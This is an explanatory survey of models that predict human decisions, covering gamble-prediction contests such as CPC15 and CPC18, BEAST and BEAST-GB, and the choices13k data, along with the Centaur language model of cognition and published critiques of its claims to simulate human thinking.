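Language models might serve as more realistic stand-ins for people. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compares them with 110 people, each of whom made 100 choices in one of four tasks and could earn a bonus by collecting points. The models had human biases but learned differently. A learner trained with such stand-ins could therefore mispredict how people's choices change with experience. Psychological models may also help to examine what language models have learned. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language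 models* (2025) suggests using psychological models as a benchmark for reward functions learned from human feedback.

Assigned goals make experiments with real people possible, and they make some failures plain, such as crashing the spacecraft. But they leave out the problem of determining whether a choice is a mistake when people have their own goals. An experimenter who paid people to choose salad over cake, for example, would already have decided that choosing cake is a mistake.

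## Contests to predict choices between gambles

People choosing between gambles have their own attitudes to money and risk, but researchers can describe the options completely. A gamble is a list of payoffs and their probabilities, such as a 5% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, so a model can have the same information about the options as the person choosing. Few other options can be described this fully. Someone choosing between two jobs knows things about them that no dataset contains, so a model may predict the choice wrongly only because it lacks those facts.

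Researchers can also generate thousands of gambles with a computer program and pay people according to the results. Economists and psychologists have used gambles to test theories of decision-making for more than 70 years. A model usually has to predict what share of people will choose each option. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares, and often multiply it by 100. On that scale, a model always wrong by 10 percentage points has an error of 1, and one always wrong by 20 has an error of 4.

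### Weighing payoffs by their probabilities

Expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each payoff by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = Σ p u(x)

Suppose the choice is between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5. Both pay $5 on average, but anyone who values each extra dollar less than the one before takes the sure $5. For example, someone whose utility is the square root of the payoff values the gamble at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 and the sure payment at about 2.24.

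Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, has a similar formula:

V = Σ w(p) v(x)

Here x is a gain or loss from a reference point, v is its subjective value, and w(p) is the decision weight. In their 1992 version, Tversky and Kahneman estimated that v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses. For gains, w(p) is the weighting curve with γ = 0.61 that Zhu and colleagues compared with their arithmetic model.

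On that curve, a probability of 5% gets a weight of 0.13. The value of $100 is 100^0.88, or about 57.5, so the gamble is worth 0.13 × 57.5, or about 7.5. The sure $5 is worth 5^0.88, or about 4.1. Prospect theory therefore predicts that people prefer the gamble, much as they might buy a lottery ticket.

The theory also explains why most people refuse an even chance of winning or losing $100. If the probability weights are the same for losses as for gains, this gamble has a value of about −30, compared with 0 for refusing. But researchers have found many more departures from expected utility since 1979. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) notes that this makes it increasingly difficult for one model to account for them all.

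### Sampling a few outcomes

BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, does without subjective weights. The organisers of a prediction competition in 2015 built it as a baseline for other models to beat. Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, describe how it works. The model simulates 4,000 people who differ in six properties, including how many outcomes they imagine and how noisy their decisions are. Each simulated person chooses between options A and B in three steps:

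1. Estimate the average payoff of each option and subtract B's from A's.
2. Imagine a few outcomes of each option, average them, and again subtract B's from A's.
3. Add the two differences and a random number that is zero on average. If the total is above zero, choose A, and otherwise choose B.

The model's prediction is the share of simulated people who choose each option. The imagined outcomes come from four sampling tools, one of which follows the stated probabilities while the others distort them. In the choice between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5, the average payoffs are equal, so only the imagined outcomes and the random number matter. Suppose that each person imagines three outcomes and uses a single tool. Before the random number is added, the tools favour these options:

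| Sampling tool | How a person imagines an outcome | Option favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Follows the stated probabilities | $5 in 86% of cases, when none of the three draws wins |
| Equal weighting | Treats every listed payoff as equally likely | Gamble in 88% of cases, when at least one draw wins |
| Pessimistic | Expects the worst payoff | $5 |
| Sign | Considers only whether a payoff is a gain, a loss or zero | $5, almost always |

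With the unbiased tool, people tend to choose whichever option will probably turn out better, even if only by a little. This looks like a wish to avoid immediate regret. With equal weighting, a rare prize influences the choice far more than its probability justifies. BEAST can therefore represent both people who neglect rare events and people who exaggerate them, while prospect theory with the 1992 estimates predicts only exaggeration.

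*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) explains the difference in terms of trust. Prospect theory assumes that people understand and believe the description of a gamble, whereas BEAST assumes that they doubt it and behave as if they were recalling similar situations and choosing what worked best then.

### The competitions of 2015 and 2018

The 2015 competition, known as CPC15, used 150 choice problems and 446 participants in laboratories at two Israeli universities. Some problems repeated the experiments that had led to prospect theory. In others, people did not know the probabilities or could learn from the results of earlier choices. The organisers published the choices for some of the problems, and entrants submitted models to predict the rest.

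Bourgin and colleagues give the errors of the entries and of several later models on the test problems:

| Model | Error (× 100) |
|---|---|
| Best of four general machine learning methods, given only the gambles | 5.52 |
| BEAST | 0.99 |
| Competition winner, a small modification of BEAST | 0.88 |
| Random forest, given quantities derived from BEAST | 0.87 |
| Neural network trained first on BEAST's predictions | 0.53 |

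An error of 5.52 means predictions were typically off by about 23 percentage points, compared with 10 points for BEAST. The machine learning methods had too few problems to learn from. No model based on prospect theory or any other established theory reached the top ten.

A second competition, CPC18, widened the range of gambles and encouraged entrants to use machine learning. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel et al., 2019) describes its design. Entrants could train their models on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. Each participant made 25 choices per problem and, from the sixth onwards, saw what both options had paid after each choice. Models had to predict how often participants chose option B in each block of five choices, which made 300 predictions. The organisers revealed the test problems only after the deadline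 for submitting code, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them.

Twenty models were submitted by the deadline, and all but one made some use of theories of decision. The winner was BEAST-GB, by Bourgin, Peterson, Reichman, Griffiths and Russell. It uses gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs are the payoffs and probabilities, simple quantities such as the difference in average payoff, and features based on the ideas behind BEAST, such as the probability that one option will turn out better than the other. It also uses BEAST's own prediction as an input. BEAST-GB's error was 0.57, compared with 0.70 for an updated version of BEAST alone.

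To find out which inputs mattered, Plonsky and colleagues removed them in groups and retrained the model. The error more than doubled when they removed BEAST's prediction, and rose by 18% when they kept that prediction but removed the features based on the ideas behind BEAST. Removing the simple quantities made very little difference.

The organisers had written BEAST and also chosen the range of problems, so the range could have favoured their model. It included unknown probabilities and feedback, whereas classical research on decisions concentrated on gambles with stated probabilities and no feedback. Plonsky and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on problems of the classical kind. They fitted four classical models to the data and used each in turn to replace BEAST's prediction in the combined model. With the best of these, a version of prospect theory, the combined model captured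 67% of the predictable variation, compared with 90% with BEAST. This is good evidence that BEAST's advantage does not depend only on the unusual problems, though the gambles still came from the organisers' range.

### How much noise leaves to predict

Even a model that predicted the exact share of the population preferring each option would make errors, because an experiment records only a sample. About 120 people faced each test problem in CPC18. If 70% of the population would choose option B, the share in a sample of 120 typically differs from 70% by about 4 percentage points, which adds 0.175 to the error. Each person chose five times per block, so the actual figure is somewhat lower.

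Plonsky and colleagues take this into account with a measure called completeness:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of model)/(error of random guessing − error of perfect model)

A model no better than guessing scores 0%, and one that makes no errors beyond sampling noise scores 100%. The winning model in CPC18 scored 92.6%, and the researchers conclude that it captures nearly all the predictable variation.

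That score makes the model look closer to the ceiling than its error does, because completeness is measured from random guessing, which is a poor starting point. Removing BEAST's prediction lowered completeness from 92.6% to 82.8% and added at least 0.57 to the error. Each percentage point of completeness thus corresponds to at least 0.058 of error, and the missing 7.4 points to at least 0.43. Noise can therefore explain at most 0.14 of the winner's error of 0.57, and about three quarters of that error was predictable in principle.

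### More data and fewer assumptions

The machine learning methods that failed in 2015 had only a small dataset, so Bourgin and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions for about 100,000 newly generated gamble problems, then fine-tune it on the human choices from the competition. This network had the error of 0.53 shown in the table, the lowest of any model on the 2015 problems. A version for CPC18 had an error of 0.48, below the winner's 0.57. However, the researchers developed these networks after the test data had become public, and they acknowledge that repeated use of a small test set can lead to overfitting.

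The other remedy was to collect more human choices. The choices13k dataset has 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. An average of 16 people answered each problem. With 1% of the training data, a network first trained on BEAST's predictions had an error of 1.6, compared with 3.9 for a network that started from random weights. With all the training data, their errors were almost identical (0.945 and 0.947). This suggests that theory can make up for a shortage of human data but helps much less when data is plentiful.

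Peterson and colleagues (2021) used the same dataset to search for a better theory. They trained a series of networks, starting with strict assumptions, such as those of expected utility theory, and relaxing them step by step. The network with the fewest assumptions predicted choices best. According to the review *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, this led to a new theory in which people combine strategies from earlier theories. The mix depends on features of the gambles, such as their highest and lowest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary.

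BEAST-GB then did better on choices13k than one of the most flexible of these networks, called the context-dependent network. In a 2024 update of their paper, Plonsky and colleagues report these errors on nearly 10,000 of the problems, averaged over repeated divisions into training and test sets:

| Model | Training problems | Error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST-GB | 176 | 1.11 |
| Context-dependent network | About 9,000 | 1.13 |
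| BEAST-GB | About 9,000 | 0.84 |
| BEAST-GB without BEAST's prediction as an input | About 9,000 | 0.86 |

BEAST-GB needed only about 2% of the data to match the network, and with all the data its error was about 25% lower than the network's. Its completeness was 96.2%, which is higher than in CPC18 even though the error is larger, because samples of about 16 people contain much more noise than samples of 120.

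The comparison makes BEAST-GB seem to need less data than it does. BEAST's designers had already tuned its settings on laboratory choices from CPC15, and the problems in choices13k come from the same range of gambles as those in CPC15. BEAST-GB therefore starts with the results of earlier experiments, which the network has to learn from scratch. The last row of the table also supports part of what Bourgin and colleagues found. With thousands of examples, BEAST's own prediction hardly matters, though BEAST-GB still has the other inputs based on BEAST's ideas.

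Other researchers have tried to improve accuracy while keeping their models interpretable. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (2024) presents AS-BEAST, a version of BEAST that learns from data. It predicts the choices in the choices13k dataset about as well as deep neural networks do, and researchers can see why it makes a prediction.

### Laboratory choices and online choices

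All these results come from training and testing on parts of the same dataset. Thomas and colleagues also tested transfer, where a model trained on one dataset predicts another. One network had learned first from BEAST and then from the laboratory choices in CPC15. Its error was 0.53 on laboratory test problems and 2.77 on test problems from choices13k, which correspond to typical errors of about 7 and 17 percentage points. Every type of model they trained predicted its own dataset much better than the others. Networks trained on choices13k predicted the laboratory choices less well than a random forest did, even though choices13k is far larger than CPC15.

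Since the problems came from the same range, the people must have behaved differently. Few problems appear in both datasets, so the researchers compared two networks, one trained on each dataset. They had both networks predict choices for the same gambles and looked for features that explained where the predictions differed. Individual payoffs and probabilities explained very little of the variance, while the difference in average payoff between the options explained 42%. The networks disagreed most when one option was clearly better. In those cases, the network trained on online choices predicted a more even split.

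The clearest cases involve stochastic dominance, where one option is at least as likely as the other to reach any given payoff, and more likely to reach some. Thomas and colleagues give this example:

| Probability of winning at least | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100% | 100% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

Nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose B. For 95% of such problems in the laboratory data, people chose the dominant option 84% to 100% of the time. In choices13k, the corresponding range was 62% to 97%.

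Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers had made noisier decisions. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the predictions of the laboratory network. A fraction g of people guess, and the rest choose as laboratory participants do, but less consistently:

predicted share = 0.5g + (1 − g)s

The share s comes from the laboratory network's prediction, after multiplying its log-odds by a factor f below 1, which moves it towards 50%. The values that fitted choices13k best were g = 0.276 and f = 0.624. They change the predictions as follows:

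| Laboratory prediction | Prediction with guessing and noise |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 100% | 86% |

With these two numbers, the network's error on the choices13k training problems fell from 2.69 to 1.49. That closed more than half the gap to the networks trained directly on choices13k. The same change raised the error on laboratory choices by about 1, so it corrected for something specific to the online data.

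The model uses only the share of choices for each option, and these shares would be the same whether 27.6% of the workers always guessed or every worker guessed 27.6% of the time. Bourgin and colleagues had excluded workers who chose the same side of the screen in more than 80% of trials, but this would not catch someone who clicked on both sides at random. Pay could also be a cause, since workers received $0.75 plus 10% of their winnings from one problem, while students in one of the CPC18 experiments earned about $11 on average. The laboratory is not necessarily the better standard. Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions and online workers did better on a similar attention check.

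These findings weaken the case for the theory from choices13k as a general account of risky choice. The readable form of Peterson and colleagues' theory assigns a single learned probability to choosing the dominant option, but the laboratory data suggest that this probability depends on who takes part and under what conditions. Dominance occurs in 16% of the choices13k problems.

BEAST-GB appears to transfer better to new settings. In the published version of their paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that it also predicts choices in experiments unlike those in its training data, and does so more accurately than direct empirical generalisation, which uses the choices observed in one setting to predict those in another. It also outperformed dozens of behavioural models on a second large dataset, where BEAST alone had predicted poorly. A model can therefore generalise beyond one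 laboratory or website, but the transfer tests show that high accuracy on held-out problems from one dataset is not evidence that it will.

### Gambles described in words

People outside experiments seldom see exact probabilities. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, had a language model turn numerical gambles into descriptions without numbers. In one problem, option A pays 1 for certain, and option B pays 5 with 23% probability and 2 otherwise. With the numbers shown, B is obviously better because it always pays more. The text describes A as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards and recommends B to people who enjoy risk, so a cautious reader could reasonably choose A.

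The researchers collected choices on 1,000 such problems, with an average of 31 people each, and kept 100 problems for testing. They compared several ways of predicting the results:

| Method | Error (× 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on these choices and on numerical gambles | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on these choices only | 1.21 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on these choices and on BEAST's predictions | 1.23 |
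| Neural network using numerical representations of the text | 1.38 |
| Features based on BEAST, extracted by a language model | 3.95 |

The fine-tuned model performed best, and theory did not help. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) also used fine-tuning on human choices to build Centaur, its model of behaviour. On gambles described in numbers, however, BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than a fine-tuned GPT-4o.

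The best result in words, an error of 1.10, may be closer to the achievable minimum than it looks, because more than half of that error could be sampling noise. Each participant chose once per problem, so if 70% of people would choose an option, samples of 31 people produce an error of 0.68 by chance alone. With only 100 test problems, small differences between the fine-tuned models mean little.

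The poor result for the BEAST features is weak evidence against the theory behind them. Marantz and Plonsky obtained these features by asking a language model questions such as which option had the better worst case, and they allowed it to answer that neither did. A person's impression of a vague description could differ from the language model's, and the answers don't measure how much better an option seems. The experiment does show that a theory that predicts choices well from numbers may be hard to apply when people have to work out what the options are.

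### How many rules a person needs

Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, used eight simple rules with no adjustable numbers to investigate whether people use many methods of deciding or only a few, which a prediction model with many inputs does not show. Three use only the worst, the best or the most likely payoff of each option. Three come from theories of salience (attention to the most striking contrast between payoffs), regret and disappointment. Two are "choose the left option" and "choose the right option".

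Several rules can usually account for the same choice. Someone who takes a sure $5 over a 5% chance of $100 could be following the worst-payoff rule or the most-likely-payoff rule, since the gamble's worst and most likely payoffs are both zero. Someone who takes the gamble could be following the best-payoff rule or avoiding the regret of missing $100. Seror assigns one suitable rule to each of a person's choices so that as few rules as possible account for most of them. The resulting index approaches 1 if a single rule accounts for nearly all of the person's choices.

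The left and right rules together can explain any set of choices, so the index is high even for meaningless data. In CPC18 it averaged 0.545 for 686 people, but those two rules alone gave about 0.52. The excess over this baseline is the informative part, and it averaged 0.028. Salience alone accounted for about 40% of the excess. Adding the most likely payoff raised the share to 71%, and adding regret raised it to 82%.

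The 82% that the three rules explain is a share of a small excess, not of everything people do. In CPC15 the excess was only 0.006, which Seror places at the limit of what can be detected. He also tested whether standard models would produce as much concentration as he observed. Prospect theory could not for 61.5% of people in CPC18, and BEAST could not for 52.9%. But when he also allowed for chance in which problems each person received, the figure for prospect theory fell to 23%. In a third dataset, a model that let each person have their own reference point failed for only 1.4% of people.

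The evidence for a small set of rules is therefore suggestive and depends on the problems people face. Many individuals also seem to choose in a more regular way than BEAST's simulated people do, a difference that BEAST's accuracy on average choices had hidden.

### From a group's choices to one person's

A model can perfectly predict the share of people who choose each option and still predict individual choices badly. If 70% of people choose option A, a model with no other information about them does best by predicting A for everyone, and it will be wrong for 30% of them. Completeness does not reflect these errors, because it measures only how well a model predicts the group. An assistant choosing for one person would need information about how that person differs from the average.

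The competitions also do not show why people choose as they do. Erev and colleagues question what anyone can learn from deeply understanding models that consistently predict poorly, and they see the results as a challenge to prospect theory's assumptions. They accept that a complex winning model may also add little understanding, and they suggest further contests that reward entrants for explaining their models on one page. But a model may predict well for reasons unrelated to its account of how people think. For example, BEAST simulates people imagining a handful of outcomes, but nobody in the competitions observed participants doing this.

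How an adviser should respond to a choice depends on the reason for it. Suppose someone takes a sure $5 over a 5% chance of $200, although the gamble is worth $10 on average. Under expected utility theory, the person may dislike risk, and an adviser should respect the choice. Under BEAST, the person may have imagined three outcomes of the gamble, none of which was the prize. The adviser could then show them the results of 1,000 plays, in which the prize comes up about 50 times. If the person still took the $5, dislike of risk would be the more likely reason.

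## General models of human behaviour

Psychologists normally build a separate model for each kind of task, so the models that win contests to predict choices between gambles cannot predict how many digits someone will remember, or how quickly they will learn which of two slot machines pays more. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes an attempt to cover many kinds of task with one model, Centaur. Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The experiments cover memory, learning, planning and decisions under risk, including the gambles in choices13k.

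### Turning an experiment into text

The developers transcribed the experiments by hand. Each document in Psych-101 contains one person's entire session and begins with instructions that follow the original study as closely as possible. In one example, the instructions are to choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C and earn as many points as possible. Each trial then has its own line. The participant presses C and gets −8 points, presses B and gets 0, then presses B again and gets 1.

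Brackets mark each key the participant pressed. The model processes all of the text during fine-tuning, but only its predictions of the keys count towards the loss. This is the same imitation loss as in pretraining. The developers used a version of LoRA, the lighter form of fine-tuning, which added about 0.15% as many weights as Llama already had. Training took roughly five days on a single graphics processor.

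Centaur predicts a choice from the text up to that point, including the person's earlier choices and what they earned. It assigns a probability to each key the person could press.

### New participants, stories and tasks

The developers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with 14 specialised models, such as a version of prospect theory for gambles. They then tried experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per response, where lower is better:

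| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model that always gave the person's actual choice a probability of 64% would have a loss of 0.44, and one that always gave it 57% would have a loss of 0.56. Centaur predicted new participants better than the specialised model in all but one experiment. Versions of Llama that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions or reasoning were no better than the original, so the gain came from training on human choices rather than from fine-tuning in general.

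The new story changes the setting of the two-step task. In the Psych-101 version, a person first chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other one. The person then chooses an alien on that planet, who may or may not hand over treasure. The test replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. For the third row, the developers used a slot-machine task with three options. Psych-101 has similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The last row comes from questions based on a law school admission test. The developers had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data.

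These comparisons put the specialised models at a disadvantage. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the developers gave each of them a single set of parameter values for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person. Centaur can adjust to each person because the text it reads includes their earlier choices. For the new experiments, the developers reused the specialised models' values from the most similar experiment in Psych-101. Random guessing among three options gives a loss of 1.10, so the specialised model's loss of 0.98 mainly shows that its old values did not suit the new task.

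### Using a predictor to improve a theory

Centaur's predictions come without an explanation, but its developers used them to improve an explanation of how people choose. In the experiment they used, people chose between two products based on ratings from four experts. Each rating was 1 (positive) or 0, and the experts' accuracy was 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%.

The developers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the choices. One of its answers was a two-step rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the most accurate expert. The developers turned this into a formula that gives each choice a probability. It fitted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study did. To compare it with Centaur, they used the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

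AIC = 2k − 2 log L

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 log L, where L is the probability that the model gives to all the observed choices together and k is the number of values that researchers adjusted to fit those choices. A lower AIC is better. The 2k term penalises flexibility, because a model with more adjustable values can fit chance patterns. For example, a rule with one adjustable value that gives each of 100 observed choices a probability of 0.7 has an AIC of 2 + 71.3 = 73.3. A second adjustable value would lower the AIC only if it raised log L by more than 1.

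| Model | AIC |
|---|---|
| Rule suggested by DeepSeek-R1 | 181.7 |
| Centaur | 72.5 |
| Revised rule | 71.7 |

Fine-tuning added about 100 million weights to Centaur, so a penalty for them would be about 200 million. Centaur's figure cannot include this penalty, but leaving it out is defensible because the developers had fitted those weights to other people's choices.

The gap between 181.7 and 72.5 showed that the rule was missing something predictable. A rule's errors alone are not enough to show this, because people also choose erratically. Suppose the rule gives a probability of 20% to each of two choices that people made. If Centaur gives the first 90%, something in the text that the rule leaves out made it predictable. If Centaur gives the second 25%, that choice may have been a slip, and changing the rule to fit it would be a mistake.

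The developers looked at the ten responses where Centaur most outperformed the rule. Where Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, people had chosen the product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a more accurate expert. In one case, product A had positive ratings from the first and fourth experts, and product B from the second, third and fourth. The rule favoured B by three ratings to two, but the participant chose A.

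The revised rule takes a weighted average of the two steps:

score = σ × expert score + (1 − σ) × number of positive ratings

The expert score gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so that the less accurate experts together can never outvote a more accurate one. A's expert score is 1.125 and B's is 0.875. The developers fitted σ, which lies between 0 and 1, to each participant. A is more likely when σ = 0.9, with a total of 1.21 to B's 1.09, but B is more likely when σ = 0.5, with a total of 1.94 to A's 1.56.

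The revised rule predicts about as well as Centaur, and a person can read it. This is good evidence that researchers can use a predictor to find the part of a theory that needs work. Researchers had used the method before, but they usually needed a large dataset to train a predictor for the task. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so the method was possible only because a ready-made predictor existed. However, the developers revised and scored the rule on the same participants, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

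The fit is more secure than the developers' conclusion that people combine two simple strategies instead of adding up the ratings weighted by accuracy. An average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With σ = 0.9, the revised rule gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21. Someone who weighed every rating but trusted the best expert far more than the others would make the same choices. The developers rejected a weighted strategy with fixed weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which could not represent such a person.

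### Predictions without the instructions

A model trained to predict human choices can learn any pattern that makes them predictable, even one that has little to do with the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. They tested the effects of the task information and the choice history separately. Centaur still outperformed specialised models when the text described no task, but it underperformed in other tasks when they removed the history.

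A participant's earlier choices can help a model predict their next one. Suppose half the participants in an experiment press the same key as last time on 90% of trials, and the other half switch keys on 90% of trials. A model that gives everybody the same probability of repeating a key has a loss of 0.69, the same as tossing a coin. A model that picks up each person's habit from their earlier choices has a loss of 0.33, even if it contains no information about what the keys do.

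Centaur's developers report a result consistent with this. They estimated the best score that noise in people's choices would allow in two experiments, one of them choices13k, and Centaur did substantially better than this limit. They attribute this to Centaur's ability to use context. A person's earlier choices can help predict the next one, and a limit calculated from the options alone leaves out that information.

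Habits of this kind are part of human behaviour, so they are a legitimate basis for prediction. But a model that relies on them may predict well and still represent little of how people do the task.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Liu and Ding changed the text of the four tasks in which Centaur predicted people best. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks when they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer J every time. When they deleted everything except the keys that people had pressed, Centaur outperformed the specialised models on two of the four.

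The researchers conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. The strictest version of their test supports the first claim, since Centaur beat a specialised model on two tasks when given only the sequence of keys. The test with an instruction to answer J is weaker evidence, because the text still included the human choices and so described a person who was told to press J but kept pressing other keys. After a few trials, a careful human reader would also predict that this person would keep ignoring the instruction. Deleting the instructions also left the record of each trial, from which a reader could work out much of the task.

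Centaur's predictions were significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so the task description does contribute to them. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study. He thinks Liu and Ding have not refuted the broader programme, because they tested only four tasks, but have shifted the burden of proof. Centaur's developers had not answered Live Science's questions about the findings by the time it published the article.

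### Simulated participants

Centaur's developers suggest using it to try out experiments before recruiting anyone, for instance to estimate how many participants a study needs. The model must then produce a whole session by itself, with its own choices added to the text in place of a person's. It may be unable to do this even if it predicts human choices well.

Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 trials, and then the other does. A person chooses the first machine for 55 trials, notices the change, and chooses the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the same model plays by itself, it never switches machines. If it switches at random on 1% of trials, its switches don't depend on the payouts.

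Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on a task of this kind, with payout rates of 80% and 20% that swapped after trial 50. People usually change machines several trials after such a swap. Centaur predicted choices better than unmodified Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less. The predictions are a limited test because the choices Centaur had to predict came from a simple learning model, not people.

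The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people choose between two machines either once or six times. With six choices ahead, they more often try the machine that looks worse, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it did the task itself, its choices did not show this difference. In the other task, a card-sorting test, people have to work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. This test was not in Psych-101, and Centaur predicted people's choices less well than a specialised model did. When it did the test itself, it made many more errors than people do, both by keeping to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

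Centaur's developers had also simulated the horizon task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, and the developers found that it did a similar amount of deliberate exploration. The two teams summarised the sessions differently. The task was designed to measure how participants change their behaviour according to how many choices remain, but a simulated participant can earn a realistic total without making that change.

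Simulated participants should also differ from one another as much as real people do. Suppose 70% of people always answer A and 30% always answer B. Over ten questions of the same kind, the number of A answers per person has a standard deviation of 4.6. A simulation that draws each answer independently, with a 70% chance of A, gets the average right but has a standard deviation of only 1.4. Almost every simulated person would give a mix of A and B answers, which nobody in the population does.

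Some of the developers' results on this are encouraging. In the horizon task, the standard deviation of rewards was 2.89 for Centaur and 2.90 for people. In the two-step task, people choose between two spaceships, each of which usually goes to a different planet. If a ship makes its less usual journey and the person finds treasure, someone who simply repeats rewarded actions takes the same ship again, while someone who plans ahead takes the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people use one of these strategies and others use a mixture. Centaur's simulated sessions had the same range, with two peaks as in the human data. This may be because Centaur's earlier choices stay in the text, so a session that begins in one style tends to continue in it.

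In Namazova and colleagues' slot-machine task, Centaur's behaviour varied widely between sessions, but not in the way people's does. In some sessions, it kept choosing the first machine long after the payouts had swapped. In others, it chose each machine about half the time, as if at random. If half of a group stayed with the first machine and the other half chose evenly between the two, the group would choose the first machine 75% of the time on average. A researcher who looked only at that average might mistake it for slow learning, even though no simulated participant was learning.

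Both sets of simulations concern variation within a few laboratory tasks. Centaur's developers note that Psych-101 largely lacks information such as participants' age, personality or income, and that most participants come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The dataset is therefore a poor basis for simulating how answers differ between social groups or countries.

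### Recall and response times

Psych-101 includes a digit-span task, in which people repeat lists of numbers from memory. Centaur predicts these responses better than a specialised model. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) tests whether Centaur has anything like the human limit on memory.

Centaur does not perform like a person in tests of memory and reaction time, although accounts of the results differ in the details. Peters (2025), in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 18*, reports that Centaur can retain lists of up to 64 items perfectly. It also failed in an unhuman way, either retaining a list completely or losing all of it. ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025) quotes a news report that gives the figure as 256 digits, compared with about seven for people. According to the same report, Centaur could be made to respond in 1 millisecond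 in a reaction-time test.

These results fit the way Centaur works, since the list stays in the text it processes and nothing forces it to forget. To predict people's recall of familiar lists, it only has to learn how often they fail at each length, which doesn't help with lists that no experimenter would give to a person. Bowers and colleagues also told the model to have a perfect memory, an instruction that a human participant could not obey. They conclude that the developers never tested Centaur severely and that it lacks the most basic constraints on human thinking.

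The objection matters less for predicting ordinary experiments than for explaining memory. But it is a serious problem for simulating new experiments, because researchers often run simulations to find out what happens outside the usual range.

People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain which response to give. Centaur's developers therefore used the uncertainty in its predicted probabilities to predict nearly 4 million human response times. Their statistical model accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 75% when it used Llama's probabilities and 77% when it used those of the specialised models.

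Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this uncertainty is calculated entirely from the predicted choices. A model that predicts choices better also gives a better measure of how hard each choice is. The result is therefore useful for estimating human response times, but it does not show that Centaur represents the time a mental process takes.

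### Prediction without a mechanism

A theory of memory should rule out some results. Orr, Cranford and colleagues observe in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that no serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes. They argue that a model like Centaur could learn either pattern if its training data contained it. Centaur's good fit to human data is then weak support for it as an account of the mind, because it would have fitted other data just as well.

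Orr and colleagues support this with an argument, not an experiment. Someone could test it by training the same model on invented participants who break such regularities and checking whether it learns their behaviour as easily as real people's.

Another objection is that people and Centaur have not done the same experiments. Psych-101 includes a go/no-go task, in which people must respond to some stimuli and hold back from responding to others. The participants did the original task, while Centaur processed a written account of it. Nobody has given people the written version, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

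Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026), in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality*, deny that Centaur is general at all. They count a model as general only if it performs well on tasks that differ in structure. They imagine a demon that can describe any task completely, including the procedure used to carry it out. Remembering digits and choosing slot machines would have different descriptions for a person, but for Centaur both consist of taking in text and producing the next token. The demon would find Centaur's task descriptions identical in all 12,720 possible pairs of the 160 experiments.

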